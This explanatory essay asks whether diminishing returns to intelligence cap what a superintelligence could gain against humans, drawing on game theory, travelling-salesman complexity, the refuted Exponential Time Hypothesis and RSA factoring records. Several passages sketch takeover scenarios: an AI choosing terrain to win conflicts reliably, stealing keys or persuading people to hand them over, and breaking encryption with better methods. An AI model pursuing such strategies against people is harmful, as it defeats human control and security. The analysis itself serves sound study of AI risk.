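# Do diminishing returns to intelligence limit what a superintelligence could gain in strategic interaction with humans?

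## What does it mean to say that intelligence has diminishing returns?

Diminishing returns to intelligence means that each further unit of intelligence, or of the computation behind it, adds less to the result than the unit before. This matters for artificial intelligence because people disagree about how much a superintelligence could gain by planning against humans, bargaining with them or persuading them. Noughts and crosses is a simple example. A child who completes a line when one is open, blocks the other player's lines and watches for double threats will never lose. A superintelligence could only draw against that child, as another careful child would. Against a child who sometimes forgets to block, a superintelligence could win, and it might win more often than another child would by steering towards positions where children tend to make mistakes.

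A superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word in 2014, is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. A strategic interaction is one in which each side's result depends partly on what the other side does, and both sides choose with that in mind, as in a board game, a wage negotiation or a war. A ceiling is the best result that a task allows at any level of intelligence, such as a draw against the careful child.

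"Unit of intelligence" is a loose phrase, and some philosophers doubt that it means much. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that intelligence is a single scale. They expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others. That is a good reason to ask about returns one task at a time, and to use "more intelligent" to mean "better at the tasks in question".

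### Three curves

People who argue about diminishing returns may have any of three curves in mind, and we can infer little from the shape of one about the shapes of the other two.

One kind of diminishing returns is in the skill gained from more computation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that AI could far outgrow human ability, but his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) also sets out the pessimistic argument. On that argument, steady gains in performance on most interesting tasks in computer science require exponentially more computing power, so an amount of work *w* brings a return of only log(*w*). *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that ten times the effective training computation adds roughly 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25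 to 100. At 50 points per tenfold increase, going from an IQ of 100 to an IQ of 1,000 would take about 18 such increases, though I would not rely on these figures.

IQ has no settled meaning far above the human range. A commenter on the post also objected that benchmark designers choose how hard their questions are, which affects the curves used to make the estimate.

Another curve relates skill to success in a single task. It is usually S-shaped, with success very unlikely at low skill, then rising steeply, then levelling off near certainty. The last curve relates success in tasks to power in the world, meaning control over money, resources and other people's choices. Its shape depends on how tasks combine and what is at stake in them.

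An invented example shows how one curve can flatten while another steepens. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computation adds one point of skill, and that every point of skill divides the number of failures per success on a task by ten. Suppose also that a valuable plan requires 100 such tasks in a row and a single failure ruins it.

| Computation | Skill | Success in one task | Success of the 100-task plan |
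|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | practically 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 90.9% | 0.007% |
| 100 | 2 | 99.0% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 99.99% | 99% |

The third point of skill adds less than one percentage point to success in the single task, which looks like a clear case of diminishing returns. The same point adds 53 percentage points to the plan's success. But it takes 900 units of computation, compared with 90 for the second point, so the plan's returns per unit of computation are also falling by then. The fourth point adds little to either success rate.

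The example depends heavily on the rule that one failure ruins the whole plan. If the planner can try each task three times, and the attempts are independent, a planner with 10 units of computation completes the whole plan 93% of the time, and most of the advantage of the cleverer planners disappears. A higher success rate on each task therefore adds less power when mistakes can be corrected than when an opponent punishes every one.

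*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* accepts steeply diminishing returns to computation, but argues that a gap of about 100 IQ points would let the smarter side win a conflict reliably, provided it can choose or create the terrain. If raising the success rate at a typical task from 10% to 90% takes 50 points, then for two sides 100 points apart there is some task at which the smarter side succeeds about 99% of the time and the other side about 1%. The argument depends on the smarter side being able to choose or create such a task. If it has to play noughts and crosses against a careful child, it will only draw.

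### Where a limit can come from

Extra intelligence may stop improving results because of the task itself, the amount of computation required, or missing information. The remedy depends on which of these is the cause.

If a task limits how much intelligence can gain, only changing the task can remove that limit. David Manheim, in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, uses chess to illustrate a bounded kind of superintelligence. A superhuman chess program still plays chess, and people can follow most of what it does because the rules limit what it can do. Manheim leaves open whether the wider world limits a superintelligence in the same way.

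A different obstacle is the amount of computation a problem requires. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. A best route exists, and the map contains all the information needed to find it, but the number of possible routes grows so quickly with the number of cities that checking them all soon becomes impractical. The futurist Ramez Naam appeals to this kind of difficulty in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), which is sceptical of self-improving AI. Faster machines and better methods do help with such problems, but only up to a point.

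Thought alone cannot make up for missing information. If two states of the world would have produced exactly the same evidence, no reasoner, however clever, can reliably tell which one it is in, because it must either give the same answer in both or answer at random. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, give the example of aliens with millennia more science than ours who try to state the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. The aliens would get it wrong, but a human could not say whether their answer was too high or too low, because they would already have thought of any correction that occurs to a human. Lacking information therefore does not reduce the aliens to our level.

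It is hard to tell from outside whether people lack information or have failed to use the evidence they have. Noah Smith, an economics writer, writes in a 2026 article republished by Asia Times that the mathematician Terence Tao sounds superhuman on mathematics but would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person on where to get lunch. Smith suspects that people may already be close to the theoretical maximum on questions like where to get lunch. Missing information explains the example at least as well. Nobody can pick a good lunch for a stranger whose tastes they don't know, and an adviser of modest intelligence who had watched the stranger eat for a year might easily choose better than Tao. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman raise a similar worry about long-range plans, which unpredictable events can upset.

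More intelligence can still help indirectly when information is missing. A clever reasoner cannot deduce a fact from evidence that does not contain it, but may notice a clue that others missed, or think of an experiment, a question or a bribe that reveals the fact.

### A game with a hidden coin

In strategic interaction, the missing information is often about the other player, and game theory has precise terms for the consequences. In one simple game, Ann hides a coin in one hand and Ben guesses which. Ben wins a pound from Ann if he guesses right and pays her a pound if he guesses wrong. This is a zero-sum game, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss.

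Suppose Ann chooses a hand by privately tossing a fair coin. Ben will then be right half the time whatever he does, and will break even on average. Ben can protect himself in the same way, by guessing at random. Each player can therefore guarantee an average result of zero by choosing at random, however well the other plays. That average is called the value of the game, and the strategy that guarantees it is called the equilibrium strategy.

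Now suppose that Ann, without noticing it, puts the coin in her right hand 60 times in 100. Ben's best response, the strategy that earns most against the way Ann plays, is to guess "right" every time. He then wins 60 rounds in 100, loses 40, and makes an average of 20 pence a round. To find this response, Ben needs an opponent model, an estimate of how Ann will behave. Game theorists call it exploitation when a player uses an opponent's predictable mistakes to earn more than the value of the game. Exploitation is risky because the opponent may catch on. If Ann starts to favour her left hand 60 times in 100, Ben loses an average of 20 pence a round until he stops guessing "right" every time.

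A superintelligence in Ben's place would earn nothing against the private toss, but it could earn something against Ann's habits. How much depends on how regular they are and how quickly it can learn them.

### Chollet's ball

The best-known recent version of the idea of diminishing returns comes from François Chollet, an AI researcher known for the Keras programming library and for tests of machine reasoning. In a series of posts in March 2026, quoted in Smith's article, Chollet wrote that intelligence "is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". In this view, increasing intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, because once the ball is nearly round, any further improvement is marginal. Chollet granted that smart humans have not quite reached the bound and that machines will also have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but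 argued that people can get most of these benefits too by using external tools.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposes a definition of intelligence that is meant to allow comparisons between two systems and between systems and humans. Under this definition, a system is intelligent to the extent that it converts experience into new skills efficiently. If two students reach the same mark, but one needed ten worked examples and the other needed a thousand, the first is more intelligent in this sense.

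Chollet's bound concerns how much a mind can extract from its evidence. It is not a claim about how much power a mind gains by succeeding more often. The distinction matters in the 100-task plan, where raising reliability on each task from 99% to 99.9% is a small improvement but more than doubles the chance of finishing the plan.

### The case for room above human level

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* starts from a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good. Good argued that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Whether this happens depends on what Yudkowsky calls returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much thinking ability a system gains when it uses that ability to improve itself.

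Yudkowsky compares AI self-improvement to the chain reaction in a nuclear pile, where *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Logarithmic returns would put AI well below 1. If a system invests a million units of work and gets back the base-ten logarithm, it gains 6 units. If it then invests the million plus those 6, it gets back only 6.0000026. Yudkowsky calls this outcome a "fizzle" and contrasts it with a "combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up economic growth, and an "explosion", in which one system improves itself very fast.

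Yudkowsky argues against the fizzle from human origins. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as we might expect if gains in intelligence became exponentially harder. Humans have also never been able to use their discoveries, from farming to computers, to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could use its discoveries to improve its own hardware and software. Yudkowsky admits that the evolutionary comparison is grossly simplified. It also covers only intelligence up to the human level, so it is evidence against the view that returns had already collapsed below that level, but much weaker evidence about returns above it.

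In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala points out that the existence of limits to prediction doesn't imply that humans are anywhere near them. Sotala accepts that small measurement errors grow over time, as they do in weather forecasts, and that for many kinds of prediction, each extension of the forecast requires an exponential increase in the number of measurements. The same may well be true of predicting how human societies behave.

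Sotala uses research on human experts to judge how much room there might be to improve on human ability. Experts mostly recognise a situation, know what usually happens next, and notice when something does not fit, rather than weighing up every option. One fire lieutenant ordered a crew out of a house because a kitchen fire was too hot and too quiet, and barely responded to water. Moments later the floor collapsed into a basement fire that nobody had known about. Sotala breaks such skill down into pattern recognition and mental simulation, and argues that machines could be substantially better than people at both.

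Sotala also reproduces a list, drawn up by the psychologist James Shanteau in 1992, of professions whose experts perform well and professions whose experts perform badly. The good performers include chess masters, weather forecasters and accountants, and the bad ones include clinical psychologists, parole officers, personnel selectors, lie-detector examiners and intelligence analysts. Nearly everyone in the second group has to predict people. Sotala argues that such work gives poor feedback, so the people who do it hardly improve with experience. If that is right, a machine that learned from millions of recorded cases might do much better than they do. But the evidence available to a parole officer may not be enough to make a good prediction, in which case the machine would do badly too. The list doesn't show which explanation is closer to the truth, and the size of a superintelligence's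 advantage over people depends on that.

### How far are people from the bound?

One way to test Chollet's claim comes from an earlier exchange. In 2017 he published an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible, and Yudkowsky answered it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Yudkowsky ranks methods of predicting a sequence of heads and tails by how many kinds of sequence each can handle.

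The least general way to predict coin tosses is a fixed rule that always gives heads a probability of 73%. It is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias but poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession is more general. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next toss a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) of coming up heads, so after four heads and no tails it gives tails a probability of 1/6. If the coin does land heads 73% of the time, Laplace's rule predicts about as well as the fixed rule within a couple of hundred tosses, and it can learn any other bias too. A human can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. The most general method is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every sequence a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It can learn any pattern that has a short description, but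 no real computer can run it.

Suppose each of these predictors takes Ben's place and guesses which hand Ann will pick. If Ann picks her right hand at random 73% of the time, someone who only counts frequencies will soon be right in 73 rounds out of 100, and neither a human genius nor the ideal method can do better. If Ann repeats the sequence right, left, left, the frequency counter guesses "left" every time and is right in 67 rounds out of 100, while a human who has seen the pattern is right in all of them. If Ann follows the binary digits of pi from some point far along, most people will see only noise and be right half the time, while the ideal method would eventually be right almost always.

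The same predictor can thus be exactly at the bound for one kind of sequence and far from it for another. Chollet is surely right that a bound exists, and it is almost true by definition that gains shrink near it. But how close humans are to the bound depends on which patterns the world contains or, in a strategic setting, which patterns other people produce. Chollet could fairly reply that machines can't reach the ideal method either, so the distance from humans to that ideal overstates the advantage any real machine could have. But neither that reply nor the image of the ball measures how far humans are from the best real machine.

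Alex Towell, a blogger who answered the March posts in April, accepts that humans are close to optimal at learning from few examples but denies that this makes them close to optimal in general. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell points out that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, even with a notebook, which can store 500 variables but does not let its owner see how all 500 interact. Towell's example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, a problem that had resisted decades of work by people with supercomputers. AlphaFold shows that people with good tools were far from the best possible performance on at least one important problem, though proteins, unlike Ann, do not change their behaviour when someone learns to predict them. Towell also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method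 beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. This is weaker evidence, because the real world does not present all possible problems equally often. MIRI made the same objection when Chollet's 2017 essay used the theorem to argue against general intelligence.

Chollet's 2017 essay also argued that if intelligence brought proportionate power, people with exceptional IQs would already run the world, and they do not. Yudkowsky answers that all humans have nearly the same brain, so we can learn little from the differences among them about what a much larger or faster brain could do. No human could have worked out Go strategy alone and then beaten the game's masters, but the program AlphaGo Zero did so after three days of playing against itself. This answer defeats the inference from human geniuses to machines in general, but it does not show that politics or negotiation resembles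 Go, where the rules are fixed and practice games are very easy to run.

Some of the disagreement is about what to count as intelligence. *The super is in the equipment not the intelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the machine's advantage to its hardware. It cites a comparison by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who notes that neurons fire 100 to 200 times a second, while chips run through billions of cycles in that time. Legg's answer to whether human intelligence marks a natural ceiling was "Absolutely not". Chollet would count speed and memory separately from intelligence. The distinction makes no difference to a person negotiating with the machine, because a rival that thinks a thousand times faster can examine a thousand times as many replies before the next offer, whether or not it learns more from each one.

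## Does the difficulty of problems like the travelling salesman cap what a smarter planner can gain?

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits each city once. The planner faces no opponent and has all the information it needs, so any limit on a superintelligence here must come from the computation required or from the task itself.

Five cities allow only 12 different tours, few enough to measure by hand. In general, *n* cities allow (*n* − 1)!/2 tours, because the cities after the first can come in (*n* − 1)! orders and each tour is as long backwards as forwards. Thirty cities allow about 4.4 × 10³⁰ tours, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 140 trillion years. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a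 fast method that works in all cases.

### The cost of an exact answer

The standard exact method, usually called Held–Karp, avoids most of this work. Richard Bellman published it in 1962, as did Michael Held and Richard Karp. Suppose a salesman has left London and visited 15 other cities, the last of them York. He could have visited the 14 cities before York in 14!, or about 87 billion, orders. The shortest way to finish the trip from York depends only on which cities remain, so he can remember the shortest of the 87 billion paths and forget the others.

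Held–Karp applies this idea to every set of cities. It starts with sets of one city, where the shortest path from London is the direct distance, and works up to larger sets. For each set *S* and each last city *v*, it tries every second-to-last city *u*, looks up the shortest path that covers the rest of the set and ends at *u*, and adds the distance from *u* to *v*. It stores the smallest total. When the set contains every city, it adds the distance home. There are about 2ⁿ sets, *n* choices of last city and *n* choices of second-to-last city, so the number of steps grows as *n*² × 2ⁿ.

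For 30 cities, that comes to about 970 billion steps, or 16 minutes at a billion steps a second. A planner with a thousand times as much computation could handle 39 cities in the same 16 minutes. With a million times as much, it could handle 48. Each extra city slightly more than doubles the work, and a thousandfold increase is only about ten doublings.

Held–Karp can run out of memory before it runs out of time. It has to store about 32 billion path lengths for 30 cities and about 21 trillion for 39. Its memory use is often a worse bottleneck than its running time, according to *Quantum Space-Time Tradeoffs for TSP and Hypercube Path via Extremal Set Systems* (2026).

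More than sixty years of research have hardly slowed the growth in computation needed to solve the general problem as cities are added. Miyamoto (2026), in *Faster Quantum Algorithms for TSP and More*, reports that no method for an ordinary computer is known to solve it for *n* cities in time proportional to *c*ⁿ with *c* below 2, even ignoring smaller factors such as *n*². Miyamoto's own method, for a quantum computer with a very large memory, lowers *c* to about 1.71. With that method, a thousand times more computation would allow a planner to handle about 13 more cities, compared with about ten more on an ordinary computer.

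These figures describe methods that must work for any distances. A planner can do much better if the cities have some helpful structure. *Traveling Salesman Problem on Graphs with Proportional Independent Set* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a method for road networks in which no city has more than three roads. Its time grows roughly as 2 to the power *n*/3, so a thousandfold increase in computation lets it handle about 30 more cities.

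Practical programs do better still on ordinary maps. The program Concorde finds a good tour and then looks for a proof that no shorter one exists, which lets it rule out huge groups of tours without measuring them. Weissman, Krumdick and Abbott (2025), in *Complexity Scaling Laws for Neural Models using Combinatorial Optimization*, used Concorde to find the shortest tours for 128 million sets of random points, including 12.8 million sets of 50 points. At a billion steps a second, Held–Karp would need about 89 years to solve one of the 50-point problems. Researchers have found the shortest tour for a case with 85,900 cities.

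So the figures of 30 and 39 cities show how little faster hardware helps a planner that uses Held–Karp and needs a guarantee for every case. They are a poor guide to what a clever planner can solve on a real map.

### How much is left to gain?

A planner that accepts a tour slightly longer than the shortest can handle much larger problems. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. On a trip of 1,000 kilometres, that would be at most 474 extra metres. Researchers can establish such a limit without knowing the shortest tour, by proving that every tour must have at least a certain length and comparing the tour they found with that length.

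Unaided people do well on small maps too. In laboratory experiments, the tours people draw by eye through ten or twenty dots are usually only a few per cent longer than the shortest, though the gap tends to grow with the number of dots.

That gap limits how much better planning can save. If the shortest tour is 100 kilometres and a person's tour is 5% longer, the person travels 105 kilometres and a perfect planner saves 5 of them, or 4.8%. In general, if a tour is longer than the shortest by a fraction *x*, perfect planning saves *x*/(1 + *x*) of its length. A superintelligence could save more only by changing the problem, for example by avoiding some of the visits or finding a better place for the depot.

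A planner can get most of the possible saving without finding the shortest tour. One whose tour is 1% longer than the shortest possible already saves 3.8% of the person's distance, and even a perfect planner would save less than one percentage point more. If the person uses a good route-planning program, most of this saving disappears. A superintelligence planning delivery routes against a firm with such a program might gain only a fraction of one per cent from its better routes.

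Weissman and colleagues measured these diminishing returns by training neural networks of 12 sizes, from about 60,000 to 6 million adjustable parameters, to plan tours of 20 random points. The average excess over the shortest tour fell smoothly as a power of the computation used in training. Under such a rule, each tenfold increase in computation removes the same fraction of the remaining excess. If the first tenfold increase cut the excess from 4% to 2%, the next would cut it to 1% and the one after to 0.5%, so each would save half as much distance as the one before.

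They also kept the size of the network fixed and raised the number of points from 5 to 50. The excess distance grew faster than the number of points. A large planner can therefore outperform a small one on a large map even when both are nearly perfect on a small map. But the trend cannot continue indefinitely, because it predicts that at about 40,000 points the trained network would do worse than one that picked tours at random.

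Nearly optimal answers are quick to compute here because distances on a map follow rules, such as that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. This isn't true of every hard problem. If the distances could be any numbers, a method that always came within 5% of the shortest tour could also tell us whether a road network allows a round trip that visits every city exactly once, which is an NP-hard problem. We would give every pair of cities without a road between them an enormous distance, then check whether the method's tour avoided all the enormous distances. How much a smarter planner can gain from a hard problem therefore depends on how good the quickly computed answers are, and we can't tell that just from knowing the problem is NP-hard.

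### Naam's argument and Branwen's reply

Ramez Naam based a general argument against runaway machine intelligence on this kind of difficulty in two blog posts, *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* and *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*. His main example is computational chemistry. Computing power per dollar has increased by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard because the computation required grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take time proportional to the square of the molecule's size.

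If designing a mind is like that, Naam argues, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. The 70% comes from a square root, since a designer with an ability of 2 could produce a mind with an intelligence of √2, or about 1.41, which is about 70% of 2. Branwen replies that this cannot be literally right, because the AI could copy itself and have an equally intelligent successor with almost no effort. This is a fair objection to the example, but it doesn't address the more modest claim that each further improvement is harder than the last.

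Branwen also fills in the steps that would lead from hard problems to weak machines. The reconstructed argument has five premises:

1. Most of the tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are in difficult classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. An agent can solve tasks in those classes only when they are small.
3. If so, the best agent will solve only slightly larger cases than the others.
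4. Solving a slightly larger case brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

If all five premises hold, an AI that became the best agent in the world would change little. If many small effects also add up to a small total, all AIs together would change little too. Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows but considers every premise questionable or false. He objects to premises 4 and 5 because small gains can accumulate.

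Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern methods that always give the exact answer, even in the worst case. Branwen points out that people rarely need all of that. A delivery firm can plan routes for its actual customers and ignore the strangest arrangement a mathematician could invent. It can also accept a route slightly longer than the shortest possible.

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, shows that a problem's worst case can be much harder than its typical case. The task is to decide whether a list of true-or-false variables can be set so that a list of conditions all hold. In the worst case, SAT is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and trying every setting of *n* variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. But Branwen quotes results from a program by Jussi Rintanen that turns planning tasks into SAT problems. In one extreme case, it found a plan for a satellite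 task with 19.89 million variables and about 70 million conditions in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to translate the task into SAT. The problem had enough structure that the program never had to undo a choice.

Another way to deal with a hard problem is to change it into an easier one. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor so that the robot always knows where it is.

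Branwen doesn't reply separately to premise 2, but the same examples count against it, since neither 85,900 cities nor 20 million variables is small. The premise is plausible only for the hardest cases, and a defender of the argument would have to show, under premise 1, that those are the cases agents meet.

**Premise 3.** Computational complexity theory describes how the work grows with the size of a problem and, by design, leaves out how long each step takes. Branwen argues that careful programming and specialised chips can make a method faster by several orders of magnitude. An agent can also get more computers, whereas Naam's models hold the computation fixed. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who writes that hardness would limit human brains as well as machines. Aaronson writes that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem quickly, as long as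 their imperfect shortcuts were better than ours.

Whether extra speed refutes premise 3 depends on how fast the work grows as problems get larger. The table shows the largest problem a planner could solve with more computation if it could already solve one of size 30.

| Growth of the work | 1,000 times the computation | 1,000,000 times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| *n*² | 949 | 30,000 |
| *n*³ | 300 | 3,000 |
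| *n*² × 2ⁿ | 39 | 48 |

In the first two rows, the faster planner can solve far larger problems, and Branwen is clearly right. In the last row, premise 3 still holds, because even a million times the computation raises the planner's limit only from 30 cities to 48. Naam's chemistry example belongs in the first row, because the work grows as the square of the problem's size.

Branwen's reply to premise 1 is therefore the stronger one. It also suggests that a superintelligence's advantage in planning would come from discovering better methods, since faster chips alone could not have raised the number of cities from Held–Karp's few dozen to 85,900. But a better method gives an advantage only until others learn it.

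### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The argument about hard problems also relies on beliefs about how hard they are in the worst case, and one of those beliefs, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), turned out to be false in October 2026. ETH concerned 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition involves at most three variables, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that, for some constant *c* above zero, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2 to the power *cn* steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables. If *c* were 0.01, every 100 extra variables would double this minimum.

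On 26 October, OpenAI released a proof that no such constant exists. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI's method solves 3-SAT in a time whose main factor is 2 raised to a constant multiple of *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*). The fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every *c*. The result also refutes SETH, a stronger version of the hypothesis. Anthropic published its own refutation, and other researchers soon posted simpler proofs.

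As *n* grows, the new exponent shrinks extremely slowly relative to *n*. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the exponent is still 97% of *n* with a million variables. With 2¹⁰⁰ variables (more than a million trillion trillion), it is 66% of *n*.

The actual method is even less practical than that. Using OpenAI's own choices of parameters, Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version that achieves the main result does nothing cleverer than try every setting until the number of variables and conditions reaches 2 to the power 131,071. That number has 39,457 digits, whereas common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe have about 80. Fortnow predicts in another post, *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that no version of the new method will ever beat the programs people already use for SAT.

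The refutation also leaves open whether P equals NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*³. Cook explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) that 3-SAT can be solved in less than exponential time, but that every known method still takes longer than any fixed power of the problem's size. Fortnow still believed in December that P does not equal NP and did not expect to live to see a proof (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

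Fortnow says that the faster method for 3-SAT doesn't give a faster exact method for the travelling salesman, because translating the travelling salesman into 3-SAT produces too many variables. A rough calculation shows why. We could describe a tour by writing each city's place in it as a binary number, which takes about log *n* true-or-false variables per city, or *n* × log *n* in all. With that many variables, the exponent in the new formula for the running time is roughly *n* × √(log *n*) × log log *n*, which is larger than the *n* in Held–Karp's 2ⁿ. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for several other problems whose solutions have to be connected. Miyamoto's account of the travelling salesman, from November, still gives 2ⁿ as the best that an ordinary computer can do.

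The refutation of ETH weakens the evidence that much faster methods for the travelling salesman problem are impossible. *Solve weighted TSP in O((2-ε)^n)*, an entry in a list of open problems last checked in August 2026, gives only one such result for the general problem, which is that the exponent of the running time must grow at least in proportion to *n* if ETH is true. With ETH refuted, that result no longer has support. Nobody had shown, even assuming ETH or SETH, that a method with a running time of 1.9ⁿ was impossible, so the refutation removes no evidence against a method that fast.

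A similar result for the special case of cities on a flat map has also lost its support. The best known exact method for this case takes time 2 raised to a constant multiple of √*n*, and ETH implied that no method's exponent could grow more slowly than √*n*. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that an older conjecture can replace ETH in many such results, with only slightly weaker conclusions. This conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, was proposed by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt in 1990. It rules out methods for SAT whose exponent grows as the length of the problem to some fixed power below 1. The new 3-SAT method does not contradict it, because the method's exponent grows faster than any such power. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no exact method for the flat map can have an exponent that grows as *n* to a fixed power below one half.

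So the exact problem is probably still very hard in the worst case, and the proof gives a superintelligence no practical way to solve it. But an AI proved that a limit many experts had accepted for 27 years does not exist. The argument that a superintelligence could never find a better method relies on limits like this one, which are mostly conjectures.

### Hard problems as a shield

The worst case matters much more if an opponent chooses a problem because it is difficult. A travelling salesman doesn't face this, because nobody places cities to make his route hard to plan.

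Sorting is a simple example. Quicksort, a popular method, usually takes about 20 to 30 million comparisons to sort a million items, but it can take about 500 billion on the worst lists. Such lists hardly ever turn up by accident, but Branwen notes that an attacker who can choose the list may be able to force the worst case and overload a computer service. One defence is to make some of the sorting choices at random, so that the attacker can't tell which lists will be slow to sort. Ann protected herself in the same way when she tossed a coin to decide which hand to use.

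Encryption uses the same idea to protect the weaker side. In the RSA system, a person picks two very large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product, which other people use to encrypt messages to that person. Anyone who could factor the product back into the two primes could read the messages. Multiplying two primes is easy, but factoring a large enough product is far beyond any known method on an ordinary computer.

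The defender needs a quick way to make problems that are nearly always hard and whose answers the defender already knows. Picking just any NP-hard problem would not be enough, because NP-hardness only concerns the worst case. The program Concorde, for example, can solve the travelling salesman problem on random maps of 50 cities. Factoring suits the defender's purpose, although nobody has proved that it is NP-hard or even that no fast method exists.

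Two records in September 2026 show how AI can weaken this kind of protection. Since 2020, the largest RSA challenge number that anyone had publicly factored had been 829 bits (binary digits) long. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu announced the factors of an 862-bit number on 3 September. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the help of Claude, the company's AI. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit factors, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

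*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis used idle graphics processors and that 2,048-bit RSA keys, the usual length today, remain out of reach of ordinary computers. The website *Is RSA broken?* describes the records as "faster engineering, not a math break". By its estimate, factoring a 2,048-bit number with the best known method would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring the 896-bit one. The standard formula for that method's running time implies that the September records' advance from 829 to 896 bits took about seven times the work.

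Older keys have much less protection left. By the same formula, a 1,024-bit number is only about 30 times harder to factor than the 896-bit one, and Weis considers keys of that length vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors. But a defender who moves from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the attacker's work by about a billion and their own by only around eight. As long as no better method of factoring appears, the steep diminishing returns that limit an exact solver of the travelling salesman problem let a defender with less computing power than the attacker stay ahead with little extra work.

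The main threat to this protection is a better method, which a superintelligence might be good at finding. Fast factoring would not require P to equal NP. A large enough quantum computer could do it with a method that Peter Shor published in 1994. The planned replacements for RSA aim to resist quantum computers, but most of them rely on the assumed difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic has reported findings on lattice cryptography, and by 1 December a panel of cryptographers called CIRG had published an initial assessment of them. Lattice-based systems, too, depend on conjectures that new mathematics could overturn.

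Hard computational problems also protect people in only some kinds of conflict. A government can use them to encrypt its orders, but an enemy can choose where to attack without breaking the encryption. In a negotiation, encryption can hide one side's notes, but it doesn't improve a bad offer.

An attacker can often get around sound encryption without breaking it. Branwen lists methods that Edward Snowden's leaks attributed to the US National Security Agency, including intercepting computers in the post to plant bugs in them, tapping private cables between data centres and obtaining keys through legal orders or break-ins. None of these methods requires factoring a large number. A superintelligence that could not factor a 2,048-bit number might still steal the key or persuade someone to hand it over.

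## How much does extra skill win in chess and Go, and can it replace missing pieces?

A chess player whose moves are only slightly worse than the opponent's can lose nearly every game, because the opponent builds on each mistake. Without an opponent, a small error can stay small. For example, a delivery route 1% longer than the shortest one wastes about 1% of the distance. Chess and Go are good places to measure how much extra skill wins, because both players see the whole board, the rules are fixed, and the best programs have been far stronger than any human for years.

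### What a rating lead is worth

Chess players measure playing strength with Elo ratings, which take their name from the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, which counts a win as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

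With a lead of 400 points, for example, the power of ten is 0.1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or 91%.

| Rating lead | Expected score | Points won for each point lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 |
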